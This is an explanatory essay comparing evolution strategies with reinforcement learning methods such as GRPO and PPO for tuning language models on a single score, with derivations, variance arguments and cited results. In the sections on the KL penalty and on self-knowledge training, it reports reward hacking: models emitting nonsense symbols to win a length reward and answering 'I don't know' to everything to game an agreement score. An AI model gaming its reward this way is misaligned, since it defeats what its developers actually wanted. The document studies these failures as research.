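# Evolution strategies versus reinforcement learning for tuning large models on a single score

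## How the two methods turn a score into a change of weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then tune it by adjusting the network to do a particular job better, such as solving arithmetic puzzles or keeping its replies short. For many of these jobs, nobody has a supply of perfect answers for the model to copy, so the developers use a score, which is a number that a checking program or a second model gives to the language model's output.

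Reinforcement learning (RL) is the standard way to tune a model on a single score. The model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. Evolution strategies (ES), an older family of search methods, add random noise to the model's weights, score each altered copy, and move the weights towards the copies that scored above average.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) claimed that ES can tune models with billions of settings, that it is less prone than RL to gaming the score, and that its results vary less from run to run. Most researchers had long assumed that ES would fail on modern language models, because a random change to billions of settings at once seemed very unlikely to be in a useful direction. How plausible the claims look depends a good deal on how each method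 changes the weights. The two methods are more similar in this respect than the usual contrast suggests, since both can be derived from the same line of calculus.

### Weights, tokens and a single score

A network's internal settings are numbers called weights, or parameters, which together form one long list, θ. The models that Qiu and colleagues tuned have between half a billion and 14 billion weights.

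Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt produces different answers on different occasions; each of these is a sampled answer. Or it can always take the most probable token. Engineers call that greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer every time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

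$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol π stands for "policy", the RL term for whatever chooses the actions. In the slides for RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the next token, an episode is one completed answer, and the reward arrives once, at the end.

Several comparisons between ES and RL use the puzzle Countdown. For example, the model gets the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3 and has to reach 950. A correct answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Suppose the checker gives 1 for a correct expression and 0 for anything else. The model may write two hundred tokens of reasoning and get only one wrong, but the 0 applies to all two hundred. This is a global score, a single number for a whole answer or batch of answers that doesn't show which part earned it. Working out which token or weight deserves the credit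 is called credit assignment. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that other kinds of tuning learn from an expert's written solution or a stronger model's token probabilities. They avoid the credit assignment problem because both sources supply a target for every token.

A bare score also has no useful slope. In ordinary training, the error changes smoothly with the weights, so its derivative shows which direction to change each weight. With greedy decoding and a right-or-wrong checker, a tiny change to one weight almost certainly leaves the most probable token at every position the same, so the answer and the score stay the same too. As the weight keeps changing, at some point a token changes and the score may jump. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

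Both methods use randomness so that the *average* score can change smoothly even though each individual score is 0 or 1. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought ES into deep learning, compares the methods by where they add this noise. Policy gradients, the branch of RL used on language models, add it to the model's outputs (action space), while ES adds it to the weights (parameter space).

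### Two estimators from one identity

Let $z$ be something random whose distribution $p_\theta(z)$ depends on the weights, and let $R(z)$ be its score. The quantity to raise is the average score. Its gradient, meaning the list of its slopes with one entry per weight, is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z) R(z) = \sum_z R(z)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(z) = \sum_z p_\theta(z)\, R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

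The first step holds because the score of a given outcome does not depend on the weights; only its probability does. The second step uses the fact that the slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$. For a continuous $z$, an integral replaces the sum. The calculation amounts to drawing some outcomes, finding for each one the direction to move the weights to make it more likely, multiplying that direction by the outcome's score, and averaging the results. None of this requires differentiating the scorer, so the scorer can be a calculator or a human judge.

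**Policy gradient.** Here $z$ is the answer $y$. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

One reward multiplies all $T$ terms. In the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of his textbook on tuning language models, Lambert describes each term as the direction in parameter space that makes one token more likely, and the scalar in front as a measure of how good the outcome was. Finding that direction requires backpropagation, which works back from the output through the layers to calculate how much each weight affected a given number. Generating and scoring the answers takes only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the network.

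**Evolution strategies.** Here $z$ is a set of weights. Draw a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and form the altered copy $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$. The change σε is the perturbation, and σ, the noise scale, is its standard deviation per weight. The copies follow a normal distribution centred on θ, whose log-density is $-\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Differentiating with respect to the centre gives $(\theta' - \theta)/\sigma^2$, which is just ε/σ. Put this into the identity and the result is

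$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big]$$

Evolution strategies need no backpropagation because the direction that would make a given copy more likely is the noise that produced it, which the program already has.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score leaves both gradients unchanged on average. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)]$ is zero, and so is its product with the constant. In practice, a baseline makes the estimates less noisy. Without one, a method given only positive scores would raise the probability of every sampled outcome and favor the better ones only by raising theirs more. For ES, using the unaltered model's score as the baseline turns the estimate into an average of $(R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)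 - R(\theta))\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. Salimans and colleagues interpret this as a finite difference, where the method steps in a random direction, measures how much the score changes, and moves the weights along that direction in proportion to the change.

ES maximises the average score of the cloud of copies around θ, which differs slightly from the score of θ itself. If one setting of the weights scores 1 but nearly all its neighbours score 0, the average around it is close to 0, and ES would favour a plateau where everything scores 0.8. Qiu and colleagues base part of their argument about reward hacking on this tendency. A policy gradient also averages, but over the different answers of a single set of weights.

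The two methods also introduce randomness at different times. ES draws its noise once per copy, before the first token, and with greedy decoding everything after that is deterministic. A policy gradient samples afresh at each token. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime (2026)*, which applies a method of each kind to robot control, contrasts the evolution strategy, which gets one number for a whole attempt, with the policy gradient, which can credit individual actions through their log-probabilities. But when the reward arrives only at the end, every token gets the same reward, including the tokens that made the answer worse. Backpropagation computes how each weight affected each token's probability, but finding out which tokens affected the score requires averaging over many answers. ES relies on averaging over many copies for both.

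Where to add noise and whether to use backpropagation are separate decisions, as a recent hybrid shows. ESRL, the method of *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies (2026)*, generates answers from a population of altered copies of the model, one answer per copy, and uses a majority vote to set the rewards. It then updates a central model to raise the log-probability of the better answers, as a policy gradient would.

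### One iteration of ES on a language model

Qiu and colleagues use a stripped-down version of the algorithm. One iteration runs as follows.

1. The program draws $N$ random seeds, one for each copy in the population. It stores the seeds and regenerates the noise from them when needed, which saves memory.
2. For each seed it adds σε to the weights.
3. The altered copy answers a set of training prompts with greedy decoding, so that any difference in score between copies comes from the weights and none from luck in the sampling.
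4. The program averages the rewards over the prompts. Each copy ends up with one number, $R_n$.
5. It converts these numbers to z-scores: subtract the mean of the population, then divide by its standard deviation.
6. It moves the weights by the score-weighted average of the noise.

The update rule is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n, \qquad Z_n = \frac{R_n - R_{\text{mean}}}{R_{\text{std}}}$$

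The factor 1/σ is absent because Qiu and colleagues fold it into the learning rate α. For Countdown, they set $N = 30$, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. They leave out most of the refinements that Salimans and colleagues used, including replacing scores with ranks and drawing noise in mirrored pairs, to test how well the basic method works without them.

An example with two weights fits on a napkin. Let there be four copies, with noise vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let them score 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.4, so the deviations are 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Their squares average 0.025, and the standard deviation is about 0.158. Dividing gives z-scores of about 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63. Now multiply each noise vector by its z-score and average over the four copies:

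- first weight: (1.26 × 1 + (−1.26) × (−1)) / 4 ≈ 0.63
- second weight: (0.63 × 1 + (−0.63) × (−1)) / 4 ≈ 0.32

The update direction is therefore about (0.63, 0.32). With α = 0.0005, the first weight rises by about 0.0003. The second rises by half as much, because flipping its noise changed the score by 0.2, while flipping the noise on the first changed it by 0.4. The copy that scored 0.2 contributed as much to the update as the copy that scored 0.6. A bad copy is informative because its noise points away from where the weights should go.

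Real noise vectors are much less tidy than those in the toy example. Each one changes every weight at once, so a copy's score mixes the effects of billions of changes, and these effects separate only when averaged over copies. Qiu and colleagues use noise that is not fully independent. Their code restarts the random number generator with the same seed at each layer of the network, which makes the noise partly correlated across layers. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant difference from fully independent noise.

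Step 5 subtracts the mean score as a baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation departs further from the derivation, because it fixes the scale of the update regardless of how widely the scores vary. If the copies score between 0.30 and 0.31, the weights move about as far as if they score between 0.2 and 0.6, even when the small spread is mostly noise. Ba and colleagues still found this normalisation to be key to effective ES training.

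Step 4 discards much of the information in the individual scores. Suppose 30 copies each answer 200 prompts. That makes 6,000 sample evaluations (a sample evaluation is one answer generated and scored), but the update uses only 30 numbers, one per copy. Two copies that solve opposite halves of the prompts get the same overall score, so the update treats them the same.

This form of ES is easily confused with other evolutionary algorithms. A genetic algorithm maintains a population of distinct models and creates each new generation by copying and mutating the best scorers, whereas this form of ES merges all its copies into a single set of weights after every iteration. CMA-ES, the best-known evolution strategy, adapts the shape of its noise during training by learning a covariance matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Salimans et al. and Qiu et al. instead use the same fixed σ for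 every weight.

### One iteration of GRPO

The plain policy gradient needs a baseline and some protection against steps that are too large. PPO and GRPO, the dominant methods in work on language models, use the same protection but different baselines.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They wanted to make several updates from one batch of samples, because samples are expensive, and found that doing this naively often wrecks the policy. Their remedy starts from the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated the sample:

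$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

PPO maximises the ratio times the advantage $A$, which measures how much better the outcome was than the baseline, but it clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

Suppose a token belongs to a good answer, with $A = +1$, and updates have raised its probability from 0.30 to 0.39. The ratio is 1.3, but the clipped term stays at 1.2 even if the probability rises further, so the token no longer pushes the update upward. If the same rise had happened to a token from a bad answer, with $A = -1$, the minimum would be the unclipped −1.3, and the token would still push its probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move too far in the direction that improves the objective, but still lets updates fully correct moves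 in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, though the second average was negative only because of a single task.

PPO usually trains a value model as its baseline, a second network that predicts the reward to come from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath (2024)*, which introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives two reasons to drop it. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses extra memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when only the last token of an answer receives a reward, because it has to be accurate at every token.

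GRPO gets its baseline from other answers to the same question. The current model samples a group of $G$ answers, the scorer gives each a reward, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If a group of four answers has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (These figures use the population standard deviation, as Ba and colleagues define it; dividing by $G - 1$ instead would give ±0.87.) Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so if the first answer contains a false start that the model later corrected, the update makes the false start more likely too. Backpropagation through all four answers gives the gradient used to update the weights.

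This is the same arithmetic as the z-score in ES, but ES standardises across altered copies of the model, each scored on all the prompts together. GRPO standardises across one model's answers to a single prompt, so it keeps the results for each prompt separate. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their scores have no spread and the model learns nothing from the reward. This happens when a puzzle is so hard that the model never solves it in $G$ attempts.

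The full objective puts these parts together. Let $C_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of answer $i$, computed with that token's ratio and the answer's advantage $A_i$. GRPO averages it over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and subtracts a penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \text{mean}_i\big[\text{mean}_t\, C_{i,t}\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

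In the original experiments, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update after each round of sampling. The ratio is therefore still exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect. The method then reduces to the plain policy gradient with a group baseline, plus the last term.

### The KL penalty and reward hacking

That last term holds the model near its starting point. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original:

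$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, "yes" and "no". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities.

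A real prompt has too many possible answers to sum over, so *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. For each token it computes $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference probability divided by the tuned probability. In the yes/no example this comes to 0.14 for "yes" and 2.39 for "no". Weighting those by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37, the same as the exact divergence. Unlike the raw log-ratio, the estimate is never negative for an individual token.

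The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and its value varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while Qiu and colleagues used 0.001 in one of their GRPO baselines. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) removed the penalty to get a cleaner comparison with ES. Methods also differ in where they apply the penalty. The usual PPO recipe for language models subtracts it from the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it directly in the training objective. A comparison with GRPO therefore applies to a particular configuration, and β is the first setting to check.

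The penalty exists largely because of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Qiu and colleagues built a task in which this is easy. They wanted short answers, so they wrote down the shortest correct reply to each prompt. The reward was minus the difference in length between that reply and the model's. For "Name one primary color" the target is "Red", but any three characters earn the maximum, including "#%&". Some of their GRPO runs with β at 0 or 0.01 ended up producing short strings of nonsensical symbols.

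A KL penalty discourages this. If the original model gave a symbol a probability of one in a million at that point and the tuned model now produces it almost every time, that token alone adds nearly 14 nats to the divergence. The protection is indirect, because the penalty applies to any departure from the original model, good or bad. A β large enough to rule out nonsense can also limit the improvement that tuning was meant to produce.

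The ES update has no such term. The original model is the starting point but does not appear in the update rule, so nothing in the rule explicitly favors "Red" over "#%&" on the length task. If the tuned model still answers in real words, the cause must be the noise, the size and number of the steps, or how rarely a random change to the weights produces a model that answers in symbols.

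## What theory predicts about the number of trials needed

On average, both estimators point in a direction that raises the expected score. But any single estimate is mostly noise, and the noise level determines how many answers a method has to generate. The usual measure of this noise is the variance, which is the estimate's average squared distance from the true gradient, summed over all the weights. Averaging $k$ independent estimates divides the variance by $k$, so a method with ten times the variance needs ten times as many trials for an update of the same quality.

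Theory predicts that the variance of policy gradient estimates grows with the length of an answer, $T$, and the number of answers that share one score, $M$, while the variance of ES estimates grows with the number of weights, $d$.

### Answer length

The best-known argument for ES concerns long sequences of actions. Salimans and colleagues approximate the variance of each estimator as the variance of the scores times the variance of the direction that each score multiplies.

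$$\text{Var}[\hat g_{\text{PG}}] \approx \text{Var}[R]\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{Var}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big], \qquad \text{Var}[\hat g_{\text{ES}}] \approx \text{Var}[R]\; \text{Var}[\varepsilon/\sigma]$$

Each token's term averages to zero whatever tokens came before it, so the terms for different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. If an answer grows from 200 tokens to 2,000, the variance of the policy gradient grows roughly tenfold. ES draws its noise once per copy, so the answer length $T$ does not appear in its formula.

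This holds only if individual actions correlate weakly with the final score, the policy gradient already has a good baseline, and the two methods explore about equally, so that Var[$R$] is similar for both. Salimans and colleagues take the first condition to be true of any hard problem. The two standard ways to shorten the effective $T$ in RL, discounting distant rewards and learning a value model, can both bias the gradient when early actions have lasting effects. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, does neither, so one might expect the full penalty to apply.

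For language models, I expect the penalty to be much smaller than $T$ suggests, because most tokens in a fluent answer are hardly random.

Each token's contribution to the variance can be estimated from the model's probabilities. The derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to the raw scores that the network assigns to the vocabulary has an average squared length of $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. This is 0.5 for a coin flip between two tokens, and about 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and one alternative. An answer with 20 coin flips and 180 near-certain tokens then has the same variance as 27 coin flips, whereas a policy that guessed at every step would have the variance of 200. This is only a rough guide, because backpropagation rescales each token's share on the way to the weights. The robot and game policies that Salimans and colleagues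 trained started from random weights, so they began without this confidence.

GRPO's baselines also reduce the variance. The formula already assumes a single good baseline for the policy gradient, but GRPO uses a separate one for each prompt. Suppose the model solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The rewards have a variance of 0.25 around a single overall baseline of 0.5, but only 0.09 around each prompt's own average. Both effects lower the level from which growth with $T$ starts, but they don't remove that growth, so a model that writes very long chains of uncertain reasoning would still need more trials.

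The ES side of the comparison also depends on answer length, but the formula leaves this out because it holds the variance of the scores fixed. With greedy decoding, a small change in the weights has more chances to flip a token in a longer answer, and one flipped token can alter everything after it. The score may then become a more jagged function of the weights as answers lengthen.

### Number of weights

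The factor Var[$\varepsilon/\sigma$] contains no $T$, but it equals $d/\sigma^2$, and $d$ is in the billions. Mathematicians knew long before deep learning that search without gradients gets harder in high dimensions. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, the direct-search and random-search methods of the 1950s and 1960s had no bounds on how the amount of computation depends on dimension. Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny supplied such bounds in a 2011 preprint. Their estimator is the finite-difference form of ES with a single copy, and each estimate takes two evaluations of the function.

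A short calculation gives the price. Let $g$ be the true gradient, and suppose that the step is small enough for the score to change linearly. The estimate is then $(g \cdot \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$. It averages to $g$, but its average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g \cdot \varepsilon)^2 \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2\big] = (d + 2)\, \lVert g \rVert^2$$

One evaluation measures the slope along only one direction, so the gradient estimate contains only noise in the other $d - 1$ directions. If $L$ bounds how fast the gradient $g$ can change, a step of size $\eta$ gives an expected improvement of at least $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} L \eta^2 (d+2) \lVert g \rVert^2$. The first term is the gain from moving uphill, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. The bound is largest at $\eta = 1/(L(d+2))$, where the guaranteed improvement is $d + 2$ times smaller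 than for a step along the exact gradient.

For convex functions that need not be smooth, subgradient methods reach a tolerance $\tau$ in about $1/\tau^2$ iterations. *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) describes $d/\tau^2$ function evaluations as the natural counterpart without gradients, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, because a finite-difference gradient takes about $d$ evaluations. For methods that compare pairs of function values, *How to Look Inside the Black Box* gives the linear dependence on $d$ as minimax optimal, which means that no such method can avoid it on the hardest functions in the class. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) proposes an estimator that uses both exponential and Gaussian random numbers, and reports a milder dependence on dimension.

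**Thirty copies of a 7-billion-weight model.** Averaging over $N$ copies reduces the noise, and the average squared length of the estimate falls to $\lVert g \rVert^2 (1 + (d+1)/N)$. When $d$ is much larger than $N$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert \cdot \lVert g \rVert \sqrt{d/N}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}$$

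A cosine of 1 would mean that the update and the gradient point the same way, and a cosine of 0 that they are at right angles. With $N = 30$ copies and $d$ = 7 billion parameters, the cosine is 0.000065 and the angle is 89.996 degrees. Moving one kilometre along this update would carry you 6.5 centimetres in the direction of the gradient. Reaching a cosine of one half would take about 2.3 billion copies for every update.

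The worst-case guarantee is also very small. With 30 copies, each update is guaranteed to make only about 1/233,000,000 of the progress of an exact gradient step. But Qiu and colleagues improved a model of about this size on Countdown with 30 copies, so their run cannot have been the worst case.

The cosine measures how closely an update follows the gradient, but not whether the sideways movement lowers the score, and this must be part of the explanation. At the learning rate that Qiu and colleagues used, 0.0005, an update moves a 7-billion-weight model a distance of about 7.6, of which 0.0005 is along the gradient. If the score were exactly linear, movement at right angles to the gradient would not change it. The harm comes from curvature, and the bounds allow the score to curve in all $d$ directions at once. Salimans and colleagues point out that the difficulty depends on the effective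 dimension of the problem, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

The linear approximation may not hold at these settings. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that for a broad class of objectives, including some with jumps, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as models grow, provided σ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 7 billion weights, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.000012, and the σ of 0.001 in the Countdown experiments is 84 times larger. Because the result concerns a limit as models grow, it does not set a cutoff for any one model, but the gap is large enough to doubt that the score is close to linear between the original model and its copies.

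### Comparing the two kinds of exploration directly

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, analyzed $T$ and $d$ together, starting with a one-step problem. A linear model predicts a number from $d$ features, and the learner sees the squared error of each prediction but never the right answer. A parameter-space method adds noise to all $d$ weights. An action-space method randomly moves the prediction up or down, uses the error to estimate which way it should move, and passes the correction back to the weights through the model's known formula. The parameter-space method needs at most on the order of $d^2/\tau^4$ rounds to bring the average excess loss within $\tau$. The corresponding bound for the action-space method is $1/\tau^4$, which doesn't depend on $d$ because the method searches over a single number.

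For tasks with many steps, their target is a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most τ. They assume that the expected total cost is a differentiable function of the weights, that neither it nor its gradient changes too abruptly, and that the total cost stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. The action-space result also requires the future cost to vary smoothly with each action. Writing $p$ for the number of dimensions in an action, such as two for a robot with two joints, they obtained these upper bounds:

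| Where the method explores | Samples needed, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Parameter space, noisy scores | $d^2/\tau^3$ |
| Parameter space, almost noiseless scores | $d^2/\tau^2$ |
| Action space | $p^2 T^4/\tau^4$ |

The experiments fitted the pattern. When a network with 21,840 weights was trained to classify handwritten digits, with a reward of +1 or −1 for each guess, a plain policy gradient learned faster than augmented random search, a close relative of ES. In artificial regression problems, adding more inputs slowed random search but not the policy gradient. On two simulated robots, the action-space method did better when episodes were short, and random search overtook it as episodes lengthened towards 200 steps. But the robot policies were linear, with only 16 and 102 weights, so this paper's experimental evidence for parameter-space search on long tasks comes from policies tens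 of millions of times smaller than the language models in question.

Qiu and colleagues cite the paper both to support their claim that RL struggles when rewards arrive late and as their source for the belief that parameter-space search becomes far harder in very large models.

Applying the rates to a language model gives very different answers depending on what counts as an action. Ignoring τ, although a tighter tolerance favours ES, the comparison is between $d$ and $pT^2$. For a model with 7 billion weights and an answer of 200 tokens, $pT^2$ is 40,000 if choosing a token counts as one dimension, as Vemula and colleagues counted the choice among ten digits. The policy gradient's bound is then lower by a factor of about 30 billion, and ES would have the lower bound only for answers longer than 84,000 tokens. If the action is instead the whole list of raw scores over a vocabulary of 150,000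 tokens, $pT^2$ is 6 billion and the two bounds are nearly equal.

The theorems do not strictly cover either reading. Tokens are discrete, so future cost cannot vary smoothly with them, and with greedy decoding and a right-or-wrong checker the score jumps as the weights change. The fourth power of $T$ also comes partly from the algorithm that Vemula and colleagues analysed, which alters one action per episode and cannot try two alternatives from the same state, because a random environment may never return to it. A language model's state is just the text so far, so software can restart from any prefix. The square on $d$ may also be pessimistic, since the classical bounds are linear in $d$. Since all three rates are upper bounds, a larger one does not prove that a method needs more samples. The analysis gives good reasons to expect each method to need more samples as a different quantity grows,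 but it can't settle which method needs more on a real model.

### Number of answers under one score

Both comparisons so far assume that each attempt gets its own score. If the scorer instead returns a single number for a whole batch, the advantage of ES is easier to calculate.

Suppose a policy gradient method samples $M$ answers to different prompts. Let $r_i$ be the reward of answer $i$, with variance $v$, and let $s_i$ be the gradient of that answer's log-probability, with variance $S$. If every answer has its own reward, the gradient estimate is the average of $(r_i - b)\,s_i$, where $b$ is the baseline. Under the approximation that Salimans and colleagues use, the variance of this estimate is about $vS/M$.

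Now let the scorer reveal only the batch average, $\bar r$. The policy gradient still works if it treats the whole batch as one large action. The log-probability of the batch is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answers, so the estimate becomes

$$(\bar r - b) \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} (r_j - b)\, s_i$$

The average reward has variance $v/M$, and the sum of the directions has variance $MS$. Their product is $vS$, which is $M$ times the variance with separate rewards. Only $M$ terms in the double sum pair an answer with its own reward. The extra noise comes from the other $M^2 - M$ terms, which pair an answer with another answer's reward and average to zero. For example, if four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the baseline is 0.4, the batch average of 0.5 gives all four an advantage of +0.1, including the two wrong ones. With 256 answers in a batch,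 the method would need about 256 batches to match one batch with separate rewards.

For ES nothing changes, since its update uses only each copy's average score anyway.

However, ES also gains nothing when each answer has its own reward. All the answers from one copy share the same noise vector, so adding up their rewards one by one gives the same update as using their average. A policy gradient can use the separate rewards because each answer has its own direction, $s_i$. ES could do the same only by giving each answer its own perturbation, as Sarkar and colleagues do with a form of noise that takes less computation. The 6,000 answers in the earlier example could then come from 6,000 copies instead of 30. On a 7-billion-weight model, the best possible cosine would rise from 0.000065 to about 0.0009, although scores based on a single answer would be much noisier.

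### Training a model to know what it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) shows how this argument works in practice and how easily it can be overstated. The study used ES to train models to report whether they know the answer to a trivia question. The model answers each question in one conversation and, in a separate one, says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point if its answer is correct and another if its report matches whether the answer was correct. A correct answer with a "Yes" therefore earns 2, a wrong answer with a "Yes" earns 0, and the other two combinations earn 1.

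The first part is meant to prevent reward hacking. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the agreement, ES produced a model that answered "I don't know" to every trivia question and then accurately reported that it did not know.

Each iteration used 32 altered copies and 256 questions per copy, and training ran for 750 iterations with the same σ and α that Qiu and colleagues had used for Countdown. The main measure, $d'$, comes from psychology:

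$$d' = \Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{correct})\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A model that says "Yes" equally often whether it is right or wrong has a $d'$ of 0, so overconfidence alone cannot raise $d'$. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, ES raised $d'$ from 0.20 to 0.93. The percentages Park and colleagues report imply that the model said "Yes" on about 58% of the questions it got right, both before and after training, while its "Yes" rate on the questions it got wrong fell from about 50% to 23%. Models of 3 to 7 billion weights from three families ended with a $d'$ between 0.89 and 1.02.

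Park and colleagues explain their choice of ES by arguing that backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across two separate conversations, which would make it impossible to optimise their agreement directly. That is true of differentiating the reward itself, but a policy gradient never does this. It can treat the pair of answers as one action. The log-probability of the pair is the sum of two log-probabilities, and backpropagation handles each conversation separately:

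$$R\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{report} \mid \text{question about knowing})\big]$$

The paper's own appendix confirms that RL can optimise the objective. In the table, agreement is the share of questions on which the report matched the result, and the last column is the average reward, which is accuracy plus agreement.

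| Model | Training | $d'$ | Accuracy | Agreement | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | none | 0.20 | 42.9% | 53.3% | 0.96 |
| | PPO | 0.31 | 42.9% | 57.3% | 1.00 |
| | GRPO | 0.70 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 1.08 |
| | ES | 0.93 | 41.9% | 68.9% | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 0.29 | 35.7% | 62.7% | 0.98 |
| | PPO | 0.38 | 35.2% | 63.7% | 0.99 |
| | GRPO | 0.87 | 35.0% | 70.5% | 1.05 |
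| | ES | 1.02 | 51.2% | 69.6% | 1.21 |

GRPO achieved nearly four fifths of ES's gain in reward on the smaller model and about a third on the larger one. ES's advantage on the larger model came entirely from accuracy, since GRPO's agreement was slightly higher. Park and colleagues conclude in the appendix that RL is a viable way to train this ability, which is hard to reconcile with the argument in the main text.

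ES still did better, and the gap was wider in a further test, for which Park and colleagues first taught the 1.5B model a set of invented facts. ES then raised $d'$ on those facts to 0.65 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas PPO and GRPO reduced accuracy on them nearly to zero. The RL baselines were fairly limited, however. Park and colleagues describe tuning over three values of β at one learning rate, with groups of four answers, and their PPO had no value model.

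The number of answers that share one score cannot explain the result. Park and colleagues compute a reward for each question and then average the rewards, so the score can be split by question. Only the two answers within a pair have to share a reward, which would make a policy gradient need around twice as many trials.

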